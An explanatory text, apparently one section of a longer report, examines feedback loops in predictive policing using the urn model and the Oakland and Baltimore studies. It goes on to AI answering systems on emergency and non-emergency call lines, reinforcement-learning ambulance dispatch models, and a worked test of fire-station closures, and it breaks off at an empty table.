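In a trial in Los Angeles that began in November 2011, the software ranked every box early each morning and put the top 20 in each police division on a map. Commanders printed the maps for roll call. Officers visited the boxes when they had time between calls and decided what to do there. The list could change every day but mostly stayed the same. In one division, 97% of a day's boxes were on the list again the next day, and 62% were on it 30 days later.

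### When patrols supply the data

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes incidents that residents report from incidents that officers discover on patrol. It first models a force that records only incidents its officers discover, and represents the records as balls in an urn.

In this model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the force draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. Areas with more recorded crime therefore get more patrols, which add to their recorded crime.

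If the two areas have the same crime rate, further patrols in the urn model do not correct an uneven start. If the urn starts with 60 red balls for area A and 40 black ones, A's long-run share of patrols will be 60% on average, and usually between 50% and 70%.

If crime rates in two areas differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a patrol that has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each visit to area A and an 11% chance in area B. B then has 52.4% of the crime, and they consider that the right share of patrols for it. But the ratio of new crime records in B to those in A is 1.1 times the ratio of patrols, so any extra patrols in B raise the crime recorded there.

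How fast this happens depends on how long the force keeps its records. In the table, each round has 1,000 patrols, and the force starts with 50 recorded crimes in each area. The figures are averages and leave out random variation.

| Round | B's share of patrols, using only the last round's records | B's share of patrols, using all records so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 51.2% |
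| 3 | 54.8% | 52.0% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 53.5% |
| 11 | 72.2% | 54.9% |
| 21 | 87.1% | 56.3% |

In the first round, 500 patrols in each area discover 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. A force that uses only those records to allocate the second round divides its patrols exactly in proportion to crime. But the second round produces about 48 records from A and 58 from B, a ratio of 1.21, although B still has only 1.1 times as much crime. If the force follows that ratio in the third round, it sends too large a share of its patrols to B.

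If a force keeps all its past data, its split of patrols drifts far more slowly. After 20,000 patrols, B's share is about four percentage points too high. The proof that B ends up with every patrol is correct, but a force with a long record and two similar areas would take an extremely long time to get close to that result.

Whether the drift matters also depends on the force's objective. A force that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would send every patrol to B and find 110 crimes per 1,000 patrols instead of 105. It would then learn nothing about A, even if crime there doubled.

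### Adding reported crime

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If the force gives reported and discovered crime equal weight, and residents report at the true rates, B's long-run share of patrols, *y*, has to satisfy:

*y* = (0.11*y* + 0.11) / (0.10(1 − *y*) + 0.11*y* + 0.21)

The numerator is the sum of B's discovered crime and its reported crime, of which only discovered crime rises with B's patrols. The denominator is the same sum across both areas. The solution is 53.6%, only about one point too high. If discovered crime has nine times the weight of reported crime, B gets 62.4%.

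Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports reduce the runaway effect but cannot remove it. That is true, but little of the effect remains when the weights are equal and the areas are this similar. The error is larger where crime rates differ more, which is also where a forecast is most useful.

Their correction filters the records before the software sees them:

1. Separate the discovered incidents from the reported ones.
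2. For each discovered incident, find the share of patrols that the forecast sends to that area.
3. Discard the incident with a probability equal to that share.
4. Give the remaining incidents to the software as usual.

Suppose 10% of patrols in each area discover a crime, but A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100. Officers then discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the force discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, nine remain from each area, and the record correctly shows equal crime.

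Reported incidents skip the third step. Ensign and colleagues also give full weight to reports from the area without a patrol that day, because police discovered no incidents there to add to the reports.

The filter requires no change to the forecasting software, but in this example it discards 82 of 100 records. Survey statisticians have a method that keeps every record and gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Both methods require the force to log where it sent officers and which incidents they discovered. Both correct only for the number of visits, so neither helps if officers search more people per visit in one area than in the other. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovery and reporting do not follow the true crime rates.

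### Oakland's drug records

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), reprinted on the AI Incident Database, made the concern about feedback widely known through a simulation. They needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug offences, which they estimated by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records from 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

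Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The simulated patrols added nothing to the records, so this first result came from bias already in them, not from feedback.

The feedback test simulated officers recording 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares then kept rising relative to the rest of the city. This shows what the algorithm would do with the extra records, but the 20% was an assumption, and Oakland was not using the software this way.

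PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime and used crime reports instead of arrests. Lum and Isaac replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, that their data also included reports that had not led to an arrest. They had picked drug crime because they could check it against an independent survey. Both answers are reasonable, but they do not show that burglary records are as distorted as records of drug use, which has no victim to call the police.

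Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland figures in their urn model. The area with the most incidents had 609 on record, compared with seven in an area chosen at random, but its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high. When the model used only crimes discovered by patrols, the busiest area ended up with every patrol, although its fair share was 61%. If reported crimes are given the same weight as discovered ones, their formula gives that area about 66% of patrols.

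### Three ways to patrol Baltimore

The Oakland simulation did not compare PredPol with older methods. Police had been mapping "hot spots" from recent crimes long before PredPol, and a hot-spot map can have the same feedback problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with two such maps in Baltimore, one using the past month of crime and the other a year or more. The maps use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each crime and adds up the bumps.

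The simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019. Each day, an algorithm assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each real crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The next day's forecast used the detected crimes and, in half the settings, a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (all crime or aggravated assault alone) and whether the forecast included residents' reports.

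The researchers measured accuracy as the share of crimes detected. Two of their fairness measures compare majority-Black and majority-White neighbourhoods, one by their average share of officers and one by officers relative to crime. The other two measure inequality in these quantities across all neighbourhoods.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings. It was the most equal between neighbourhoods in six, and had the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure. The one-month map was the most unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight.

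The changes over time were less favourable to PredPol.

| Settings out of eight in which, over 300 days... | PredPol | One-month map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods grew | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| The racial gap in officers relative to crime grew | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| The racial gap in average share of officers grew | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy fell | 5 | 6 | 3 |

By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings. In most settings, its inequality between neighbourhoods also changed the slowest. One likely reason, as with the urn, is that a long record dilutes each day's new data. PredPol used an equally long record but gave recent crimes extra weight.

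The direction of the bias depended on the data. Using data on aggravated assaults, PredPol increasingly favoured Black neighbourhoods when placing officers. It shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crime, and those it over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton. Different algorithms also often over-policed different neighbourhoods when given the same data, so Semsar and colleagues attribute the bias to both the data and the choice of algorithm.

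Earlier researchers had blamed either the data or the theory of crime built into the model. Akpinar and colleagues blamed the data after finding, in a simulation of Bogotá, that two different algorithms both missed hot spots in districts where victims reported less crime. Chapman and colleagues blamed the theory. But when they removed the feedback in a simulation with randomly placed crime, no hot spots formed. Semsar and colleagues take this as evidence against blaming the theory.

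The Baltimore study is a fair comparison of algorithms, but a weaker test of how biased they would be in use. It treats police records as a complete list of crimes and assumes the same 40% reporting rate everywhere. If police had under-recorded crime in some neighbourhoods before 2019, the simulation would treat the low counts as accurate. All eight settings kept the feedback on, so some of the trends may reflect seasonal changes in crime between January and October.

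### Are victims' reports enough?

Defenders of these systems say that the urn model describes the wrong kind of data. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most place-based systems forecast crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. The Los Angeles trial used only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, but their argument is good. In the urn model, reports alone create no runaway loop as long as patrols do not change how much people report.

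A fixed bias can remain. If two areas have equal crime but residents report 60% of it in one and 40% in the other, the first will get 60% of the patrols. That share will not grow, but the software will never detect the error. The Markup (2021), a news organization that analysed PredPol's forecasts, notes that white and better-off people are less likely to report crimes than Black, Latino and poor people. If so, reported crime would exaggerate the difference in crime between poor and wealthy districts.

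Patrols might also affect how much crime residents report. After London closed police stations, people farther from a station seem to have reported fewer minor crimes. If residents similarly report less where they rarely see an officer, reports will also depend on where patrols go, and the feedback loop will return.

### What the field trials measured

Brantingham and colleagues also looked for bias in the arrests from the Los Angeles trial. On each of 510 test days across three divisions, officers had received either the software's map or a crime analyst's, chosen at random. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, and total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower with the software.

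Police made about twice as many arrests in the patrol boxes chosen by the software as in those chosen by analysts. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra crime in the software's boxes, because arrests per reported crime were no higher there. This suggests that officers had not become quicker to arrest.

The trial lasted five to eight months in each division and could not have detected a feedback loop that builds up over years. The software retrained every day on the past year of records, including days when officers had followed the analysts' maps. Any distortion in the records from software days or analyst days would have affected the forecasts for both. The analysts also relied on recent crime maps, so the two methods could share the same bias. The trial did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

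The Markup later obtained arrest records from 11 jurisdictions and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction for that time. But only one police agency supplied enough data to show whether officers had followed the predictions, so arrest rates may have stayed the same because officers mostly ignored them.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compares similar places with and without an instruction to patrol. In November 2019 an unnamed American city added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes its officers received, but the software kept calculating the old boxes in the background. The patrols increased the racial disparity in arrests. The disparity grew for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell, and there were signs that arrests of Black people for traffic incidents rose.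 The study is stronger evidence than the Los Angeles trial on what happens in a box, because the same algorithm produced both groups of boxes.

### Loops in the data and loops in the world

The remaining defence is that patrols prevent crime. In Los Angeles, at the average level of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% when officers used the software's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, reports the software's advantage as statistically significant. But Brantingham and colleagues, who had an incentive to favour the software, say the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that it did better.

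Evidence from outside that trial also suggests that patrols deter crime. Jabri found about three fewer serious crimes per 1,000 PredPol boxes and no sign that crime had moved to the surrounding boxes. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) summarizes a Dallas study that found violent crime fell by an average of 11% in targeted hot spots during the first year, also without displacement.

Deterrence creates a different feedback loop from the one in the urn model. In the model, a neighbourhood's actual crime rate stays the same while the recorded rate drifts away from it. When patrols prevent burglaries, the actual rate falls, and even an accurate record would change.

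Patrols can lower or raise the number of recorded crimes. If patrols prevent burglaries, residents report fewer of them, and the next forecast moves officers elsewhere. This counteracts a runaway loop, but the model does not account for the effect of police on crime, so it can also withdraw patrols from a place that is quiet only because officers were there. Drug possession and traffic offences work the other way, because more patrols usually lead to more recorded offences. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the forecast uses.

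A force can correct a loop in the data by filtering its records or checking them against a survey of victims, but neither will stop a harmful loop in the world. Lum and Isaac cite research linking heavy police scrutiny to worse mental and physical health. If heavy policing also made people lose their jobs and led to more crime, the recorded increase would be real, and sending more patrols in response would raise crime further. None of these studies measures such an effect.

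A feedback loop in patrol data sends officers to the wrong places, which can lead to needless stops in one area and too little protection in another. It would become a cascade only if the misplaced patrols caused more crime, and that crime led to still worse placement.

A simulation can represent both loops if it tracks crime separately from the police record. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) does this for Bolivia. It includes two effects that the Baltimore simulation lacks: residents may report more crime because they trust the police more, even if no more crime occurs, and patrols at a hot spot can push some crime elsewhere.

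### Where forecasting stands in 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Place-based forecasting continues elsewhere. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists the knife crime model used by West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example, and warns that hot-spot systems can increase stop and search in the areas they select. According to Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore's police began using predictive tools around 2018 without first testing their long-term effects on the city.

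Some newer systems select people as well as places. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page cited a 404 Media finding that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, and pass the resulting intelligence to local police. The police then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Such a system resembles the urn with discovered crime alone more closely than burglary forecasting does, because no victim reports what a search might find. If the units learn from these stops, they will learn almost nothing about drivers the police did not stop.

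## Machine learning in dispatch and call handling, 2019–2026

Emergency control rooms have adopted machine learning most visibly for answering phone calls. Researchers have also built programs that learn which unit to send, but have tested them only in simulations.

### Answering the phone

In about 2024, fewer than a dozen localities in seven US states were using or testing AI in their 911 centres, according to NCJA's *AI bots help understaffed overworked 911 dispatch centers*. New systems are now introduced almost every month, mostly on non-emergency lines. Police in La Mesa, California, had one by July 2026, and ABC 10 News San Diego's *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls* (2026) says the aim is to shorten waits. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a phased introduction at a regional dispatch centre,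 and *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports similar plans in Boulder. The Salt Lake Valley centre set a launch date of December 4, 2026, and people will still answer 911 calls there, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

The largest call count comes from Lake County, Indiana, where an assistant called AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months during a staffing shortage, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. The count doesn't measure how often AVA misunderstood callers.

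Routine calls can compete with emergency calls for the same staff. According to the *AI and NG 9-1-1 fact sheet* from NTIA, a US government agency, every call to a traditional centre passes through one queue, however urgent it is. Arlington County, Virginia, first used its call-diversion system for calls about a severe windstorm. The system compared what callers said with a list of phrases and offered to text them a link to the information they wanted, according to *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. Callers who declined went into the queue for a person.

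Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, reports that the city lets AI answer 911 calls only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The program asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except yes, in any language, returns the caller to the queue. It tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were in it or have something to add.

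This removes one of the causes of the overload that London's ambulance service suffered in 1992, when repeat calls tied up the call takers. The design is also cautious, because a caller whose accent the software cannot understand loses a few seconds and then waits for a person, as they would have done anyway. The remaining danger is that a witness might mistake a second crash at the same junction for the first. The city has used the tool for two years and calls it a success, but Tyler gives no figures for waiting times or mistakes.

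Britain's police non-emergency number, 101, receives 20 million calls a year, about four million of them meant for councils, health advice lines and other bodies. The government's announcement, *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, describes software that matches the caller's reason for ringing to a list and redirects non-police matters before the caller joins the queue. Fifteen forces piloted it. Cumbria Police, which took 118,870 calls to 101 in the year to March 2026, has since put it into regular use. The emergency number, 999, works as before, but the government plans to use AI to transcribe calls to both numbers.

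Removing a fifth of calls can shorten waits by much more than a fifth. If ten people answer calls averaging four minutes, and there is enough work to keep nine of them busy, the standard queueing formula for random calls gives an average wait of 2 minutes 40 seconds. With a fifth fewer calls, the average wait falls to 22 seconds. The real gain would probably be smaller, because misdirected calls are often short.

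The government estimates savings of up to £8.5 million a year but has not said how often the software sends someone to the wrong place. If it wrongly diverted one in 1,000 of the 16 million calls that are for the police, it would misdirect 16,000 calls a year. Callers have to confirm that the software has understood them and can always ask for a person, so the true rate may be far lower. The savings estimate also covers only police time. Someone still has to deal with a noise complaint, so the queue could move from the police to a council with too few staff.

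### How a dispatch program learns

In reinforcement learning, a program makes a choice, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make higher-reward choices more likely. *OPTIC-ER* (Tonwe, 2025) applies this method to emergencies in Rivers State, Nigeria, where most facilities are in the south, around Port Harcourt. Its design adapts a 2019 method for planning delivery routes.

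The **state** is the information available to the program at each decision. In OPTIC-ER, it contains the type of incident (health, fire, security or transport) and three facts about each of 184 facilities: its travel time, whether roads connect it to the incident, and how much slower the facility is than the best option.

The **action** is the choice of one facility. The program cannot choose one that is unreachable or of the wrong type.

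The **reward** depends on the minutes lost by not choosing the fastest facility. If facility *j* is *t*ⱼ minutes from the incident and the fastest is *t*\* minutes away, then:

reward = 1 − α(*t*ⱼ − *t*\*)

With α set at 0.05 for illustration, choosing a clinic 14 minutes away when another is 10 minutes away scores 0.8, compared with 1 for choosing the closer clinic.

Tonwe generated 2,000 simulated incidents for training, placing 60% around towns and industrial centres and scattering the rest across the state. The simulator takes travel times from a table of shortest routes, calculated as if vehicles always moved at the same average speed.

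During training, the program makes the choice many times. Each time, it gives every facility a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and receives the reward. A second part of the program, the critic, predicts the reward beforehand. If the critic predicts 0.7 and the 14-minute clinic gives a reward of 0.8, the program becomes more likely to choose that clinic in similar cases. When it later picks the ten-minute clinic and receives 1, it shifts more strongly towards that one. After 3,500 rounds of training, it chose the fastest facility every time.

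### A perfect score on 197 incidents

Tonwe then tested the program on 500 new incidents. It again chose the fastest facility in all 197 incidents that had a solution. The other 303 had none, presumably because the road data showed no route to a suitable facility. Some of those gaps may be errors in the map, which had disconnected roads that Tonwe partly corrected by hand. Those 303 incidents received no help in the simulation, but they did not lower the program's score.

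Across the 197 incidents, the fastest facility to reach was an average of 31 minutes away. Choosing the nearest facility without considering the roads added 17 minutes. The program therefore cut the average by about 36%, which agrees with Tonwe's claim of more than 35%.

The improvement comes from the table of routes, though, not from learning. The state already includes how much slower each facility is than the best one, so the right answer is always the suitable facility with a zero beside it. A few lines of ordinary code could find that zero without training. An ordinary neural network, which Tonwe trained for comparison, found it in only 2.5% of cases. The result is useful for network design but does not show that dispatchers need a neural network.

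Tonwe describes the reward as fair because it penalizes a mistake equally in a village and a city. But *t*\* is fixed for each incident, so subtracting it never changes which facility is best, and the program makes the same choices as one that minimizes travel time. A villager an hour from the nearest clinic and a city resident five minutes away both produce a reward of 1.

Tonwe addresses the villager's hour-long wait separately, by mapping badly served districts and proposing new facilities. For example, one new health facility in Khana would cut the average response time there from 19 minutes to just over five. This estimate, like New York's firehouse siting model, assumes that every facility is always free to respond.

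Tonwe assumes an unlimited supply of vehicles, so sending an ambulance to one caller leaves no fewer for the next. Each incident is treated as a complete episode, which removes the main reason for using reinforcement learning in dispatch, namely to account for how one decision affects later ones. Tonwe acknowledges the simplification and plans to add limited numbers of vehicles and live traffic before any trial in a real control room.

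### Keeping patients out of hospital

*Ambulance Allocation for Patient-Centered Care* (Stratman, Boutilier and Albert, 2025) presents a model that aims to keep as many patients as possible out of the emergency department, rather than to maximize speed. Many patients who call an ambulance could be treated at home or taken to a clinic, but only some crews have the training or video link to a doctor that this requires. The model determines where to base those crews and when to send them. It also caps at 5% the chance that all of a station's ambulances of one type are out.

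Machine learning, trained on American ambulance records from September to December 2021, supplies two of the model's inputs: how many patients could avoid hospital, and how well a dispatcher could identify them by phone. Only about 37% of the patients whom a dispatcher would flag as able to avoid hospital proved able to do so when a crew examined them. The model therefore allows for sending two crews at the start, or a second one after the examination.

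In the simulations, about a quarter of the ambulances in Hamilton, Ontario, were equipped for the new kind of care. The service achieved 83% of possible diversions when it could send more than one ambulance to a patient, and 33% when it could send only one. Perfect information from the phone call would have raised the 33% only to 58%.

The model also improves on the hypercube model by counting the time a first crew spends waiting for a second as part of its job, which reduces the station's availability. But it assumes that care and handover for a patient taken to hospital always total 49 minutes, plus travel, however many ambulances are queuing outside. It would therefore miss much of the benefit of diversion in a place such as Victoria, where each patient kept away from hospital might free other crews sooner.

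The study's weaker point is that its measure of success does not include whether patients recovered. The program learned which patients were suitable for diversion from those whom crews had not taken to an emergency department, including some who had refused to go. The researchers then set the cut-off so that about 16% of patients qualified, to match an earlier estimate. A patient left at home by mistake counts as a successful diversion, and if they call again the next day, the model treats the call as unrelated.

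### Putting a price on the wrong ambulance

The preparedness rule that Guigues and colleagues tested on Rio de Janeiro's calls calculates in advance how often each station would run out of ambulances, then solves a small optimization problem for each decision. It uses no reinforcement learning. With 16 ambulances, the advance calculation took four days on a desktop computer, but each decision took a few milliseconds.

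The rule calculates a total penalty for each response. A minute's delay counts four times as much for an urgent patient as for others. Sending a basic ambulance to someone who should preferably have an advanced one adds 6,000, and sending an advanced ambulance where a basic one would do adds 1,500.

These numbers amount to medical judgements. If the penalties are in seconds, like the paper's response targets, and the effect on future calls is ignored, the rule will make an urgent patient wait up to 25 minutes longer for an advanced ambulance. It will also pass over a nearby advanced ambulance for an urgent patient whom any crew could treat, if a basic one would arrive no more than about six minutes later. Such a delay would be dangerous in a cardiac arrest, where speed matters more than advanced skills. Guigues and colleagues warn that the numbers are examples, not guidelines, because good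 predictions of patient outcomes do not exist for most emergencies.

| | Tonwe | Stratman and colleagues | Guigues and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fewest minutes lost on each incident | Most patients kept out of emergency departments | Lowest cost of delays and unsuitable ambulances, now and later |
| Role of machine learning | Makes the choice | Estimates patients' needs | None |
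| Calls used in the test | Invented incidents in Rivers State | Simulated calls in four Ontario regions | Simulated calls based on Rio's records, January 2016 to February 2018 |
| Length of each simulated run | One dispatch | Seven days | Not stated |

None of the three models includes drones, but Guigues and colleagues plan to add drones, motorcycles and helicopters to the fleet in later work.

### The case for looking ahead

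A program that considers future calls can achieve shorter average response times than one that always sends the nearest ambulance. Suppose a town has one ambulance in the centre and one on the outskirts, and a patient between them is four minutes from the first and six from the second. Another call will come before the ambulance returns, with an 80% chance of being in the centre and a 20% chance of being on the outskirts. The remaining ambulance can reach a patient in its own area in two minutes, or one in the other area in 12. Sending the central ambulance to the first patient gives an expected total response time of 14 minutes for the two calls, compared with 10 minutes for sending the one on the outskirts.

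The two patients wait an average of 14 minutes if the central ambulance goes first and ten minutes if the outer one does. A program trained on single dispatches would send the central ambulance, while one trained on both calls would learn to keep it back.

Larger simulations support the idea. Guigues and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Schmid in which a method closely related to reinforcement learning consistently outperformed the usual practice of sending the closest ambulance and returning it to its home station. However, an early preparedness rule sometimes did worse than sending the closest ambulance, and another policy produced far fewer late arrivals but a much longer average response time.

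Programs could also adapt faster than printed plans. Retraining a program after a bridge closes or a district grows might take days, but only if someone updates the simulator first.

An explicit objective also lets a city decide how much inequality to accept. In the example, keeping the central ambulance back saves time overall, but a second patient on the outskirts would wait 12 minutes instead of two. A city could add a penalty for that longer wait. A rule Lee proposed in 2011 multiplies the average preparedness of all zones by 1 − *G*, where *G* is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Two zones scoring 0.3 and 0.1 have an average of 0.2 and a *G* of 0.25, so the plan scores 0.15. A plan that gives both zones 0.18 has a *G* of 0, so it scores 0.18 and ranks higher despite its lower average.

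A fairness term is easier to inspect than a dispatcher's habits, but it can still favour the wrong people. Lee later pointed out that the preparedness score divides by demand, so quiet zones get high scores and have too much influence on the average.

### What the simulated city leaves out

All three models draw their calls from fixed patterns. A late ambulance or an unsuitable diversion never leads to another call, and a spreading fire never empties the neighbouring fire station. A program trained in such a simulator cannot learn to avoid these harms, because the simulator leaves them out.

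Short runs would hide slow damage even if the simulator did include it. In the hypothetical district based on Wallace's equation, the cut in fire service leads to the loss of hundreds of buildings within eight years, but damage grows by only about a tenth of one building in the first seven days. Stratman and colleagues ran each version of their system for one simulated week 100 times, or nearly two years in total, but this would not reveal slow damage because every run starts again with the same city.

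Rewarding a program for shorter response times can also make service worse. Suppose a fire service trains a program to minimize the first engine's response time and scores it only within the city limits. The program could learn to keep engines near the districts with the most calls and to send one engine where two are needed, because the second does not improve the score. The average response time would fall, but the score would not reflect that fires needing a second engine burned longer or that towns outside the city that rely on its engines waited longer for help.

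A larger reward for the second engine and a wider boundary would each correct a different part of this. Damage that raises next year's demand is harder to include, because the designers would need to know how many later fires a badly fought one causes. Nobody has measured that number for New York. If the designers guessed too low, the program would treat a closure as safe, and if they guessed too high, it would keep engines waiting for fires that didn't happen.

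## Testing an allocation plan before it is used

To test a proposed fire station closure, a city can calculate how many later fires each badly fought fire would have to cause for the closure to do lasting damage, then judge whether the true number could be that high. The city doesn't need to know the exact number to do this.

Suppose a city has twelve fire stations with one engine each and has to close two. The East district has old, crowded housing, seven stations in 10 square miles, and 4.2 calls an hour on a busy evening. The West district is newer, with five stations in 14 square miles and 1.8 calls an hour. Each call takes half an hour of engine time, so three engines are busy on average across the city. The city could close two stations in East, two in West, or one in each.

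### What the stations are for

The city should first list the outcomes it cares about and check how well response time predicts each one. For home fires, Britain has a published formula. The government gave fire services a mapping tool that predicts the loss of life and property under different arrangements of stations and crews, as Milburn explains in *Introduction to the Fire Service Emergency Cover (FSEC) Toolkit*. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *2012 updates to the Fire Service Emergency Cover toolkit* (2013) estimates the share of people killed, among all those killed, hurt or rescued, from the response times of the first and second engines, *t*₁ and *t*₂:

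share killed = 0.31 × 0.0129*e*^(0.0668*t*₁) + 0.69 × 0.85 × 0.0229*e*^(0.06*t*₂) × (0.994 + 0.0435*t*₂/*t*₁)

The 0.31 is the share of incidents that need one engine, and the 0.69 is the share that need at least two. The published formula seems to have a misplaced bracket, because taken literally it gives a death rate of about 85%. The version here gives 2.9% if the engines take six and eight minutes to arrive.

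Even the corrected formula can give a misleadingly lower death rate when the first engine arrives later. In houses, 92% of incidents need at least two engines. If the first engine takes seven minutes instead of six and the second still takes eight, the predicted share of people killed falls slightly, from 3.20% to 3.19%. A city should therefore not use the formula to test a change that delays only the first engine.

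Fire crews in this city also go to cardiac arrests. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* cites large registries in which each extra minute of response time cut the odds of surviving with the brain intact by 10% to 15%. Among the study's own patients, however, those who waited longer were more likely to have their hearts restarted, perhaps because they differed in other ways. Survival curves are also unreliable far from the data used to fit them. *Timing is survival*, a study of four Norwegian municipalities, gives the implausible estimate that calling ten minutes earlier would raise survival in Bergen from 47.7% to 98.5%.

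The link between response time and death is weaker for road crashes. *Effect of emergency medical service response time on fatality risk* found that the odds of a freeway crash being fatal rose by 2.6% per minute of delay, but it cites another study in which longer response times were sometimes associated with fewer deaths. Dispatchers send help fastest to the worst crashes, which can hide the benefit of a faster response.

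A police plan would need a different list. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman wrote in 2013 that there was no direct evidence that rapid response affected detection or crime. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier later compared neighbouring places on either side of police boundaries in Greater Manchester, in *The effect of police response time on crime clearance rates* (2018). Responses that took 10% longer lowered the clearance rate by 4.7 percentage points, according to jasher's *Police Are Taking Longer To Respond*.

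Sending officers out of their beats to shorten response times can increase crime in the beats they leave. *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention* tracked Dallas patrol cars throughout 2009 and found that when officers left their beats to answer calls elsewhere, a 10% drop in police presence led to 7% more crime there. A test that measures only response time would miss this increase.

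### Three objectives, three different closures

The table compares the options on a busy evening. The drive times are calculated from Walker's typical speeds and the square root law, with *k* set to 0.6 and only free engines counted. If stations are scattered at random, the second-nearest engine is one and a half times as far away as the nearest. Each response time also includes three minutes, the English average, for taking the call and leaving the station.

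The death estimates assume that 100 people a year are killed, hurt or rescued in home fires, and that fire crews are first to reach 100 people in cardiac arrest, ten of whom survive with brain function intact. East accounts for 70 of each 100. The odds of surviving a cardiac arrest fall by 12.5% a minute. Most hours are quieter than this, so the estimates are on the high side.

| | No closure | Both in East | One in each | Both in West |
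|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engine's average drive (minutes) | 2.24 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.46 |
| Gap between East and West (minutes) | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 1.18 |
| Calls per engine per hour, busier area | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Second engine's drive, slower area (minutes) | 3.48 | 3.49 | 3.90 | 4.60 |
| Extra deaths a year, home fires | – | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fewer intact survivors a year, cardiac arrests | – | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

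A city that wants the lowest average drive would close one station in each area. One that wants equal access would close both in East, where the engines are fastest and busiest. The third objective limits the worst case. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (2026) divides the estimated risk Λ(*s*) around each station by its number of vehicles *n*(*s*), and makes the highest result as low as possible:

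minimize the largest Λ(*s*)/*n*(*s*)

If the city measures risk by calls, it would close both stations in West under this objective. But "worst case" could also mean the longest drive, in which case the city would again close both stations in East.

Closing one station in each area and closing two in West give averages that differ by one second, so the average hardly helps to choose between them. Reporting only the slower area's time can also hide a change. Closing both stations in East raises that figure only from 3.48 minutes to 3.49, because West was already at 3.48, but the second engine in East takes 39 seconds longer. The city needs to see the change in every area, for both the first and second engines.

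The Christian Regenhard Center reports that in 1998 the Colorado Springs council took the response levels its fire department was achieving across the city and required them in each of nine regions. The first company had to arrive within eight minutes at 90% of incidents. Unless every region was already equally fast, at least one must have been failing the standard when it took effect.

Adding a fairness formula to an allocation model does not guarantee better worst-case coverage. *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics* (2021) compares plans for storing disaster supplies in Brazil. It found worst-case coverage of 18% under an efficiency model, 54% under one fairness formula and 14% under another.

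### Letting the city respond

The table treats next year's calls as fixed. A closed-loop simulation lets them respond to the service. For East, a very simple version repeats four steps each year:

1. Calculate how many engines are busy and how long the second engine takes to arrive.
2. Raise the rate at which damaged buildings damage others if that drive has grown.
3. Add the newly damaged buildings and subtract the repaired ones.
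4. Adjust next year's calls for the number of damaged buildings.

East starts with 100 burned or empty buildings, which account for a tenth of its calls. With all stations open, each of these buildings damages 0.2 others a year and owners repair a quarter of them, so their number falls by 5% a year. The spread increases by *q*% when the second engine's drive gets 1% longer. The value of *q* is unknown, and the table uses 2.

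| Year | Damaged buildings in East, no closure or both in West | One closed in each | Both closed in East |
|---|---|---|---|
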